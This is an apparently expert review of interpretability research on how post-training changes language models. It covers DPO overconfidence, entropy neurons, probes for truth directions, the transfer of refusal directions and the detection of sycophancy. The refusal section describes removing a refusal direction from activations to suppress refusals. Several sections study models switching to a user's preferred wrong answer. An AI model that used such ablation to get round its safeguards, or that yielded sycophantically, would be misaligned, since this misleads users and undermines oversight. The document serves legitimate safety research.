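At layer 16, in the middle of the network, the lens's probabilities had much lower entropy in the chat model than in the base model, by 2.72 standard deviations. (Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the tokens.) This conflicts with the claim that overconfidence arises strictly in the late layers. Huang and colleagues do report that entropy stayed above 2 nats before the surge, but with Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens it can be as high as 10.4, so it could have fallen a long way and still been above 2. The logit lens may be unreliable at layer 16, so this is weak evidence for an earlier change. It is still more relevant than the surge, because it is a comparison between the two models.

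Their theoretical argument doesn't identify a layer either. In DPO, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

which is negative for every finite Δ, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap. Huang and colleagues infer that the model does this by scaling up its final scores. But a token's score is the product w · h of its row in the unembedding matrix and the final activation. The gradient for w is proportional to h, and the gradient for h is proportional to w. Each training step therefore pushes on both the matrix and the layers that produce h, and the loss doesn't favour one over the other.

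Their training runs support the link between the DPO loss and the margin. Over ten epochs of DPO on Mistral-7B, the first-token margin rose from 3.61 to 4.51. When they modified the loss to stop rewarding gaps above a ceiling, the margin never exceeded 3.78. After eight epochs, the model trained with the modified loss made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for standard DPO.

They also trained probes to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. At layer 24, the AUROC was 0.781 before DPO and 0.786 after ten epochs. They conclude that the distortion is confined to the final scores. But these probes could have given the same AUROC even if training had doubled the distance between right and wrong answers in the middle of the network.

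### Neurons that control sharpness

The entropy neurons described earlier act much like a temperature, and they would be a simple explanation for a change late in the network. When one of them fires, it adds a vector to the final activation, nearly at right angles to the directions that distinguish one token's score from another's. The more strongly it fires, the longer the activation becomes, and the final normalisation then divides by that length.

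Suppose the final activation has a length of 10 and entropy neurons add a component of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is about 14.1, so normalisation multiplies all differences between token scores by 0.71 compared with before. The chat model's log-odds for the Curie question would fall from 2.41 to 1.70, and its probability of "yes" from 0.92 to 0.85. If post-training made these neurons fire less, the differences would grow and the model would become more confident.

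This mechanism can raise confidence only so far. To raise the log-odds from 0.41 to 2.41, the activation would have to shrink to about a sixth of its length while the part that affects the scores stayed the same. That would be possible only if components with no direct effect on the scores made up 97 per cent of its squared length before it shrank.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes, for example, a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that increases the entropy of the output. It also describes *token frequency neurons*, which move the output towards or away from how often each token occurs in ordinary text. These neurons also change confidence, but they can change the ranking of tokens as well.

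Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons explain the difference between base and tuned models. For each neuron in the last feed-forward block, they calculated how much its output vector changes each token's score, adjusted for vector length. The variance of these changes across the vocabulary is low if they are similar for all tokens. They picked the 10 neurons with the lowest variance from the quarter with the longest output vectors.

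The base and tuned models shared most of their entropy neurons. Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version shared 8 out of 10, and the Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B pairs each shared 9. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning shared 10 with the Llama-3.1 base model and 8 with the Mistral base model. The shared neurons also had nearly the same weights, by a measure that combines vector length and variance. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the differences in confidence.

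The result rules out a simple version of the explanation, in which post-training creates new entropy neurons or rebuilds the old ones. But the test used only the neurons' weights and did not measure how strongly they fire, which depends on the activations that reach the last layer. The same 10 neurons could fire half as strongly in the chat model and make it more confident. A large overlap was also likely, because post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes each only a little. The selection rule also selects neurons that affect all tokens alike, so it would miss most token frequency neurons.

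### A circuit behind stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise the confidence a model states. They studied two chat models with about three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model first answered a question and then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. Before it produced that number, they measured how much it favored high numbers over low ones by subtracting the average score of low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from the average score of high ones, such as 80 and 90.

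They then took wrong answers that the model had stated with high confidence and replaced them with the right answers, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Surprisingly, this sharply lowered the stated confidence in some cases, and they used those cases to find the circuit. For each connection between parts of the network, they estimated how much of the drop passed through it.

In Qwen, the most important parts were nearly all feed-forward blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they included feed-forward blocks near the end and attention heads in layers 13 and 14 of 28, about halfway through. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 most important connections, less than 1 per cent of the total, the bias towards high numbers fell by 74 to 79 per cent.

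They also shifted the outputs of the top 10 parts away from the direction associated with high confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. These interventions show that the circuit causes high stated confidence, but the low error in Llama doesn't establish that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Llama's Brier score after the same intervention was 0.161, and if about a fifth of its answers were right, a constant confidence of 20 per cent would give nearly the same score. A weaker shift gave a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, perhaps because it kept more of the differences in confidence between answers.

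Both models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that post-training built or strengthened this circuit. Zhao and colleagues say the next step is to compare checkpoints from different training stages. Stated confidence also differs from the probability of an answer, because it depends on the scores of number tokens later in the text. The parts of the network that set those scores may play no role in setting the probability of "yes" in the Curie example.

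*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with its chat version, although it studies agreement with the user rather than confidence. It swapped activations between prompts to identify attention heads that influence this behaviour. Of the 10 most important late heads, 9 were the same in both models, and the effect sizes in the two models had a correlation of 0.96. Among the early heads, 7 of 10 were the same and the correlation was 0.68. This suggests post-training reorganised the early heads more than the late ones. It doesn't rule out that post-training strengthened the late heads' effects, since the correlation would stay the same if every late head's effect had doubled.

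A difference between two models' internal states may also have no effect on their output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) averaged activations at each level of output entropy and found that a base model and a chat model represented this entropy along very different directions. But the base model was reading ordinary text while the chat model was reading its own, and within a single chat model, the directions differed almost as much when it read another model's text instead of its own. Steering along the chat model's entropy directions also barely changed its output entropy. Similarly, the lower entropy at layer 16 in Mistral could accompany the added confidence without causing it.

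### Moving activations and output matrices between models

If post-training had changed only the last layers, the activations before them would be identical in both models, and moving them from one model to the other would change nothing. Du and colleagues moved activations between the models using pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded an activation while one model processed the true statement and inserted it at the same place while the other model processed the false one. They measured how much this changed the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE".

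Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues interpret this as post-training keeping the old representations of knowledge and adding new ones. Any failed transfers of activations from before the last layers are evidence against the loose readout account, because training must have changed something earlier in the network. But the experiment was about judging statements, and the new representations may not affect confidence. Du and colleagues also found that the directions separating true from false statements remained similar, so some of the base model's structure survives.

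If the strict account is right, exchanging only the output matrix should carry the change from one model to the other. Laubrock's exchanges, described earlier, carried over almost none of the change in ranking. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) reports a similar exchange in models fine-tuned on new facts. Replacing the fine-tuned matrix with the original left the overall pattern of results the same and lowered accuracy only at the first entity in the sentence. Accuracy was measured as how often the right token was among the top five, so, like Laubrock's measure, it would miss a change that made every answer more confident without reordering the tokens.

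The best evidence for such a change comes from adjusting the scores directly. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of their RLHF model by dividing all its scores by 2.5. Multiplying the base model's unembedding matrix by 2.5 would create the same kind of overconfidence, so a change in the strict readout could account for most of the miscalibration in that model. But the final layers could produce the same scaling by reducing the activity of entropy neurons, and earlier layers could do so by strengthening the signal they pass on.

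A shift in the scores that can differ for every prompt can reproduce any tuned model. Adding the difference between the tuned and base models' log-probabilities to the base model's scores gives exactly the tuned model's distribution. This works wherever in the network the change arose, so reproducing the tuned model helps locate the change only if the shift is restricted to a simple form. Shifting each token's score by the same amount on every prompt is equivalent to adding an offset in the readout. Changing the unembedding matrix by ΔW shifts the scores by ΔW · h, where h is the base model's normalised final activation. Any part of the tuned model's behaviour that no single ΔW can reproduce must come from changes in the earlier layers.

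One could measure that part with *head tuning*. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) describes this as training the output matrix while freezing everything else. One could train the base model's output matrix to match the chat model's probabilities, then measure how much of the chat model's excess confidence the tuned model reproduces on new questions.

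The output matrix, which is the readout in the strict sense, can't be the only source of the added confidence. Chat templates alter confidence without altering the matrix, and exchanging the matrix leaves most of the ranking unchanged. The matrix may still contribute a uniform sharpening, which these exchanges would not have revealed. Readout in the loose sense includes the last layers, where a confident answer becomes visible with the logit lens in both base and chat models. Post-training also changed earlier layers, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much of the added confidence comes from them.

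## Does the direction that separates true from false statements survive?

Post-training changes layers well before the output, so it could have changed what those layers represent about truth. Du and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 by comparing each base model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with the developer's own chat model. For simple factual statements, a direction fitted on the base model separated true from false in the chat model about as well as one fitted on the chat model itself.

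### The difference-in-means probe

The direction t is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones. The probe gives a new statement with activation h the probability σ(h · t) of being true. Du and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each statement, from layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then t is (2, 0), a typical true statement scores 6, and a typical false one scores 2. The scores rank the two correctly, but both are above zero, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the probe labels both true. Subtracting the overall average, (2, 1), from each activation first would change the scores to 2 and −2, and the probe would label both correctly.

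Du and colleagues' formula has no such centring step and no offset, but their high accuracies suggest that the scores somehow fell on both sides of zero. If they centred each model's activations separately, they would have removed any uniform shift from training, and the probe could not have detected it.

It is also unclear which prompts were used to learn t. According to the main text, each prompt contained four worked examples, two true and two false, followed by the statement to be judged and the words "This statement is:". According to an appendix, t was learned from bare statements, and the four examples were used only in the steering experiments. The appendix is probably right, because it is more specific.

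A probe applied just before a model answers may pick up the coming answer instead of the truth. This is less likely with a bare statement, which asks for no answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe applied just before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.000 in a version trained with a reward and 0.985 to 0.998 in a control version that worked from instructions. An AUROC of zero means perfect separation with the sign reversed, so the information was still there. The difference between the two versions also disappeared in a better-matched comparison.

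### Frozen probes on chat models

Du and colleagues used six sets of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The otter is a mammal". They fitted each probe on five sets and tested it on the sixth, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning the wording of one template. The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly for the Llama family.

| Test set | Statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe |
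|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | 81.06 | 95.91 | 94.65 |
| Spanish words | 354 | 97.16 | 98.94 | 95.18 |
| Inventors | 406 | 92.72 | 92.18 | 88.73 |
| Animal classes | 164 | 97.20 | 96.46 | 98.75 |
| Chemical symbols | 186 | 92.02 | 95.13 | 96.18 |
| Scientific facts | 561 | 77.05 | 80.86 | 82.47 |

On the chat model's activations, the base probe averages 93.2 per cent accuracy and the chat model's own probe 92.7 per cent. The base probe falls furthest behind on animal classes, by 2.29 points, or about four statements. It also averages higher than the model's own probe on the Llama version with only supervised fine-tuning (91.3 against 90.6 per cent) and on Mistral's chat model (89.0 against 87.2 per cent). The base probe can score higher because both probes are tested on a set of statements they weren't trained on, so the score of the chat model's own probe is not an upper limit.

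These results pass two of the four tests described earlier. True and false statements are still separable in the chat model, both by its own probe and along the old direction found by the base model's probe.

The first row of the table suggests that the scale changed. The same probe, applied to the same statements about cities, was right 81 per cent of the time in the base model and 96 per cent in the chat model. Training must have moved the activations relative to the cutoff, or pulled the true and false groups further apart, or both. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing AUROCs would help.

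This conclusion rests on three of the four tuned models. Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral version with only supervised fine-tuning from the probe experiments because its performance was at the level of guessing, but they don't make clear whether they meant the model's answers or the probe's. In their causal tracing experiments, the same model judged most kinds of statement well, including those about cities. If its probe was at chance, either the truth direction did not survive in this model or this method couldn't find it.

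### How far a direction can turn unnoticed

Du and colleagues also report a high cosine similarity between the truth directions of the base and tuned models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, two random directions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.82 is therefore strong evidence of a shared origin, though it means the two directions are 35 degrees apart.

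A probe can still work after a rotation of that size. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

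Easy statements are a poor way to detect a moderate rotation of the truth direction, and most of Du and colleagues' statements are easy. Suppose the probe's scores for true and for false statements each follow a bell curve, with averages 4 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.998. A rotation of 35 degrees leaves 82 per cent of the gap along the old direction, and if the spread stays the same, the AUROC drops only to 0.990. If the averages were 1.5 standard deviations apart, the same rotation would lower the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.81.

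Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, these rotated by similar amounts. So a rotated direction doesn't necessarily mean that training changed that concept in particular, since much of the activation space may have rotated with it.

### Steering with the base model's direction

Du and colleagues tested whether the direction still affects answers by adding or subtracting t at layers 8 to 12 in Llama and 8 to 13 in Mistral. They wanted to make the models call false statements true and true statements false.

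They measured success by how much of the possible change the push achieved. Let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements. Its highest possible value is 1, so the effect of steering is

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

For example, if P rises from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89. For true statements, they used the corresponding formula in the other direction.

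In Llama's chat model, the base direction had an average effect of 0.78 over the six sets, and the chat model's own direction had an average effect of 0.76. The largest gap in favour of the chat model's own direction was 0.03, on Spanish words. In Mistral's chat model, the averages were 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. Pushing along the base direction therefore still changes the answers, so the direction meets the test of use.

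Whether the push is as strong as before is less certain, because it was measured in probabilities, which hide differences in log-odds near 0 and 1. For the false statement "The city of Paris is in China", either direction raised the probability of "TRUE" in Llama's chat model from about 0 to 0.94. In the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the probabilities after steering were 0.99 and 1.00. Du and colleagues also added each vector at its full length, so a longer one would have pushed harder. If post-training made later layers respond twice as strongly to the same truth signal, these results could look much the same.

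### Where the facts take effect

Du and colleagues chose which layers to probe by *causal tracing*, which works like the exchange of activations in the previous section but within a single model. While the model processes a false statement, they replace one activation with the matching one from a true statement. If the answer moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", it depends on information at that location.

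Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of the locations that matter. Du and colleagues averaged the maps over up to 487 pairs of statements per set. In both base and tuned models, the important locations were at the subject, the object and the last token. In the Llama family, the base and chat models' maps had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 on all seven sets of statements. One of these sets came from the supervised fine-tuning data, so the result also holds for facts used in post-training.

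However, the method used to draw the maps favours a high correlation. It divides the range of values into 20 equal bins and sets everything in the lower ten to zero, so locations that matter little in both models agree perfectly. The remaining values run from 0.1 to 1, and at individual locations the base and chat models differed by as much as 0.5. The method also rescales each map to its own range, which removes any overall change in strength. If every replacement had twice the effect in the chat model, its map would look the same. The maps are good evidence that both models draw on facts at roughly the same locations, but they can't show that the representations there are the same.

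When activations were exchanged between models, those from the base model usually worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. This could happen if tuning added a second truth direction. Suppose the base model writes a truth score of 2 along a direction u, and its later layers read only u. The tuned model writes 1 along u and 1 along a new direction v, and its later layers add the two. An activation from the base model then gives the tuned model the full score of 2, but an activation from the tuned model gives the base model only 1, because its later layers don't read v.

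If post-training had replaced u with v entirely, the base model's activations would have given the chat model a score of 0. Their success suggests that the chat model can still read the old representation, and the failures in the other direction suggest that it has gained a new one. But the old signal can't have stayed at full strength unless the new one interferes with it. If the chat model still wrote 2 along u, the base model would read 2 without that interference, and the exchange would work both ways. In the example, the direction would survive, since a frozen probe along u would still rank the chat model's statements perfectly, but its scores would be half as large.

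Another possible explanation for the base model's failure is that replacing an activation replaces everything in it, including whatever the chat model has learned about dialogue and style. Du and colleagues also show these results only as heat maps, without an overall success rate, so it is hard to judge how large the asymmetry is.

### Refusal as a contrast

The results on truth would mean little if any direction fitted on a base model also worked in its chat model, regardless of what the direction represented. Du and colleagues therefore applied similar methods to refusal. They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, and chose the layer and token position where the resulting direction r worked best. To suppress refusal, they removed the component along r from every activation, at all layers and tokens. To induce it, they added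 r at one layer. The table shows the share of responses that opened with a phrase such as "I can't", for 100 prompts of each kind.

| Chat model | Harmful requests, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
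| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the chat model's own direction controls refusal almost completely, while the base direction does little, so the method can detect a change when there is one. Du and colleagues also count Qwen as a failure of transfer, but it is a partial exception, because removing the base direction cut its refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as much as removing its own direction did. The version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning also gave mixed results. Removing the base direction left its refusal rate at 0.99, but adding it made the model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests.

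The base models may have had little refusal mechanism to transfer, which weakens the contrast. Llama's base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17 per cent. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the public checkpoints of an OLMo model. The base model had no working refusal direction by this method, but the model had one after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through DPO and RLVR. On this evidence, post-training largely builds the mechanism for refusal, whereas the truth direction already works in the base model. The failed transfer shows that the method can detect a missing direction, but not that it could detect an existing one that had turned by 20 or 30 degrees.

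The low cosine similarity between refusal directions may partly come from comparing different positions in the prompt. The best position for the direction was the fourth token from the end in Llama's base model and the last token in its chat model.

The kind of training can also matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a variant with reasoning, and ORPO (a form of preference training) in each of three models of about eight or nine billion parameters. Each objective moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other two produced. A truth direction that survives one kind of post-training may therefore not survive another.

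### Which training the chat models had

The models in Du and colleagues' truth experiments were probably not trained with online reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers during training and learns from the reward they earn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Llama's developers also tried PPO, an online algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. Each round used new comparisons between answers from recent models, so the training partly reflected the model's own behaviour. Post-training also included examples that taught the model to decline questions it kept getting wrong. The base model's truth direction still transferred, even though post-training addressed how the model handled its own uncertainty.

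Mistral's chat model appears to have had only supervised fine-tuning. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* describes it as a fine-tuned version of the base model, and the *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* presents it as a quick demonstration of how easily the base model can be fine-tuned. The experiments thus cover supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in models far smaller than today's leading ones, and don't show what a long run of reinforcement learning would do. Tsatsos had hoped to include models trained only with reinforcement learning, but the checkpoints he found had activations almost identical to the base model's, with cosines of at least 0.9998, so he couldn't use them to test whether a probe still works after the activations change.

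### Simple facts and harder questions

"The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a more familiar combination of words than "The city of Paris is in China", so a probe fitted on such statements could partly measure familiarity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for related shortcuts by training classifiers on the wording alone. One classifier, trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y", got every statement of the form "x is smaller than y" wrong, presumably because a large first number makes the first kind of statement true and the second kind false. On the same test, published truth probes were right 7 per cent of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent in the larger Llama-2-70B. Testing on a new topic, as Du and colleagues do, guards against shortcuts in the wording of one set, but not against familiarity, which would help on every topic.

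Negated statements help test whether a probe tracks truth or only which words usually go together. "The city of Paris is not in China" is true, even though Paris and China rarely go together. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B's chat model. From layer 4, probes fitted on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. They ranked both kinds correctly only in the middle layers.

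Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses its sign when a statement contains "not". At layer 12, each accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Du and colleagues fitted their Llama probes at layer 12, and their six datasets consist mainly of statements without "not". Part of what survived post-training in their experiments may therefore be the direction that reverses. Fitting the probe on both plain and negated statements, at a later layer, would better test whether the general direction survives.

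The layer at which a probe works also depends on how hard the question is. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes could judge sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and statements that required counting through a list of cities only at much later layers than simple facts. Probes fitted on simple facts also generalised poorly to judgements that took several steps. Multi-step problems are closer to what RLVR trains on, so a stable direction for capital cities at layer 12 is little evidence that a signal for the correctness of a long calculation is stable too.

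*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) compares base and chat models on more complex questions. It moves probes between models using a learned map that translates one model's activations into the other's. When the map was fitted on data that included prompts from the task, probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, transferred between base models and their chat versions. When the map was fitted on general text, probes for ARC, a set of school science questions, transferred poorly into base models. Because a learned map can undo a rotation between the two models' activations, successful transfer shows that the models hold related information, but it doesn't show that the original direction still works.

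None of these tests measures whether a probe's score tracks how certain the model is. Suppose a base model is 60 per cent sure of one true statement and 99 per cent sure of another. A true-or-false probe classifies both correctly if it scores both above the cutoff, even if it doesn't score the second higher. If post-training moved every true statement to the same high score, the probe's accuracy would not fall, but its scores would no longer distinguish a guess from firm knowledge.

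Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, come closer to testing a graded quantity. They fitted probes on base models to predict numerical estimates that the chat versions normally refuse to give, then applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions. Some predicted the chat model's estimates about as well as probes fitted on the chat model itself, but others did much worse. A graded quantity can therefore keep its direction through post-training, though not reliably. But the probes predicted the model's answers, accurate or not, and were scored by correlation, which is unaffected by changes in scale or offset. The quantities were also properties of people and places, not the model's confidence in an answer.

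The false statements in Du and colleagues' datasets are also all factual errors that nobody in the prompt has endorsed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred better between sycophantic answers and other falsehoods in base models than in chat models. A direction that survives for false statements about cities may therefore not carry over to false answers given to please a user.

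## Are all kinds of falsehood still represented alike?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements distinguished honest answers from sycophantic ones with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. Probes trained the same way on the chat versions reached only 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. This is the main evidence that post-training changes how a model's representations of ordinary falsehood and sycophancy relate to each other.

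### Five kinds of truth and one kind of lie

The researchers used five kinds of statement. *Definitional* statements are true because of what their words mean ("A triangle has three sides"), *empirical* ones are facts about the world, *logical* ones follow by inference, *fictional* ones hold within a story ("Peter Pan can fly"), and *ethical* ones concern whether an action is right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, and the researchers presented these as a model's replies to the request "Please tell me a fact." The ethical statements came from an existing benchmark and did not use this request. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages.

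The sycophantic answers came from asking a model the same multiple-choice science or maths question twice, the second time adding a biography of an expert user and the answer that user preferred. Suppose the model first chose A. In the sycophantic case, the user prefers D and the model switches to D. In the matching honest case, the same user prefers A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe has to detect that the model has departed from its original answer, not just that it agrees with the user.

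An answer that differs from the model's original answer can be true if the original was wrong. The researchers therefore built one version of the set from questions the model had first answered correctly, and another from questions it had answered with a probability above 0.5. Both gave similar results.

In the chat version of Llama 70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds of falsehood worked well on the other four, but the AUROC on sycophantic answers was only about 0.55. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on that set had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its scores would have given 0.72, so it was partly tracking literal truth with the labels swapped.

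To compare base and chat models, the researchers trained probes on four kinds of statement, leaving out the ethical ones. If the scores of honest and sycophantic answers follow bell curves with equal spread, the base models' AUROC of 0.74 means that the average scores were 0.91 standard deviations apart. In the chat models, the gap was less than half as large, at 0.43 and 0.32 standard deviations. A probe for ordinary falsehoods was therefore poor at detecting sycophantic ones even in the base models.

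A smaller Llama pair showed the same pattern. Two Qwen pairs showed it only when the researchers made the penalty on large probe weights 10,000 times stronger. The Llama figures seem to come from that stronger penalty too, which may be partly why the 70B chat model scored 0.62 here but about 0.55 in the main experiment.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

The researchers also compared the probes' weight vectors. Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether a probe trained on one set would work on another, so they used *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

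cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, whose entries give how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The probes' scores for an activation x are u · x and v · x, so uᵀΣv is the covariance between their scores. Dividing by the square root gives their correlation. The similarity is therefore high when the two probes tend to give high scores to the same test examples.

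Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they appear nearly opposed. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation between them, the Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. It is high because the probes differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first. Such uneven variance is common in language models. Llama 70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but in these data they varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions.

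Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived the reason. Let s be the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations of the probe's score. For groups of equal size with bell-shaped scores,

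AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe trained on the test domain separates the groups almost perfectly, the similarity to that probe is close to

s / √(4 + s²)

Both curves level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.41, and 0.62 to about 0.21. In every model, layer and subject area Ying and colleagues tested, the fit explained at least 93 per cent of the variation. For difference-in-means probes, the kind Du and colleagues used, it explained 79 per cent.

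The factual and sycophancy probes were also less similar in the chat models than in the base models. This is largely the same finding, since similarity and AUROC are so closely tied. The lower similarity doesn't prove that either direction turned. If the variance of the first coordinate in the example fell from 100 to 9, the similarity would drop from 0.83 to 0 even if both weight vectors stayed the same.

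### Why a failed probe doesn't mean a lost signal

A probe trained on facts may miss a general truth signal because a more specific signal is stronger. Suppose the activations for factual statements contain a general signal of 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false, and a factual signal of 3 or −3. A difference-in-means probe weights the two signals in the ratio 1 to 3. Suppose the general signal also separates honest from sycophantic answers, but the factual signal varies in those answers for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 3. The probe's average scores for honest and sycophantic answers then differ by 2, while the factual signal gives the scores a standard deviation of 9, so the AUROC is about 0.56. A probe that used only the general signal would separate the answers perfectly.

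In the chat version of Llama 70B, a probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single set. One direction can therefore still separate true from false across all these cases after post-training. That direction may combine separate signals, though, rather than reflect a single shared one. If one signal were active only for facts and another only for sycophantic answers, a probe that added them together would work on both sets.

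To look for both general and specific signals, the researchers trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions worked across all the sets. After removing these and other directions that several sets shared, they trained a new probe on each set. Most of these probes still worked on their own set but were close to chance on the others. The chat model therefore holds some information about truth that is useful across many sets and some that is useful in only one.

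Steering gave a different result for the general direction. The researchers used the directions to alter Llama 8B's activations on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the right answer started with 60 per cent of the two answers' combined probability, these changes would move its share to about 61 and 58 per cent respectively.

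The general direction came partly from sycophancy data, but the test used plain facts. The researchers suggest that this mismatch explains the harm. A direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the general signal affects sycophantic answers. It also didn't compare base and chat models, so it can't show what post-training changed.

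### How the factual direction can survive

Du and colleagues' frozen probes continued to separate true from false statements in chat models. That fits the new results, because a direction can still separate true from false statements about cities and animals while sycophantic answers shift along it. Honest and sycophantic answers might lie 0.91 standard deviations apart along the factual direction in the base model and 0.43 apart in the chat model. The same direction would still place "Paris is in France" well above "Paris is in China" in both models.

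But the activations for sycophantic answers may not have changed, because the spectrum study trained new probes in each model instead of reusing one. Perhaps the general signal is the same in both models but the factual signal is stronger in the chat model, so a new factual probe relies on it more. Applying the base model's factual probe unchanged to both models' activations on the same sycophantic answers would test this. If the AUROC stayed at 0.74, post-training would have changed mainly what a new probe learns to use. If it fell to 0.62, the activations would have changed along the old probe's direction.

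### Whose answers did the models read?

The sycophantic answers were sampled from a model's own output, but the paper doesn't specify whether the base models read the chat models' answers or produced their own. Either design could create part of the gap.

If the base models read the chat models' answers, the set contained questions on which the chat model had been sycophantic, and this selection could handicap the chat model's probes. To see a stronger form of the effect, suppose two equally good models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, mostly different ones. On the 10 questions that the first model got wrong, it scores zero and the second scores about 90 per cent. The 70B chat model changed its answer in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and more often when it was less confident, so the set probably overrepresents questions on which its truth signal was weak.

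If each model produced its own answers, the two sets contained different questions. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 base and post-trained checkpoints and separated two quantities that together determine whether an answer changes: the model's initial lead, in log-odds, for its own answer over the one the user suggests, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 will switch if the suggestion removes 1.5, but a chat model with a lead of 4 will keep its answer even if the suggestion removes 3, twice as much. They found that post-training made answers firmer. A chat model may therefore give way on different questions from its base model, and a factual probe may be less accurate on those questions.

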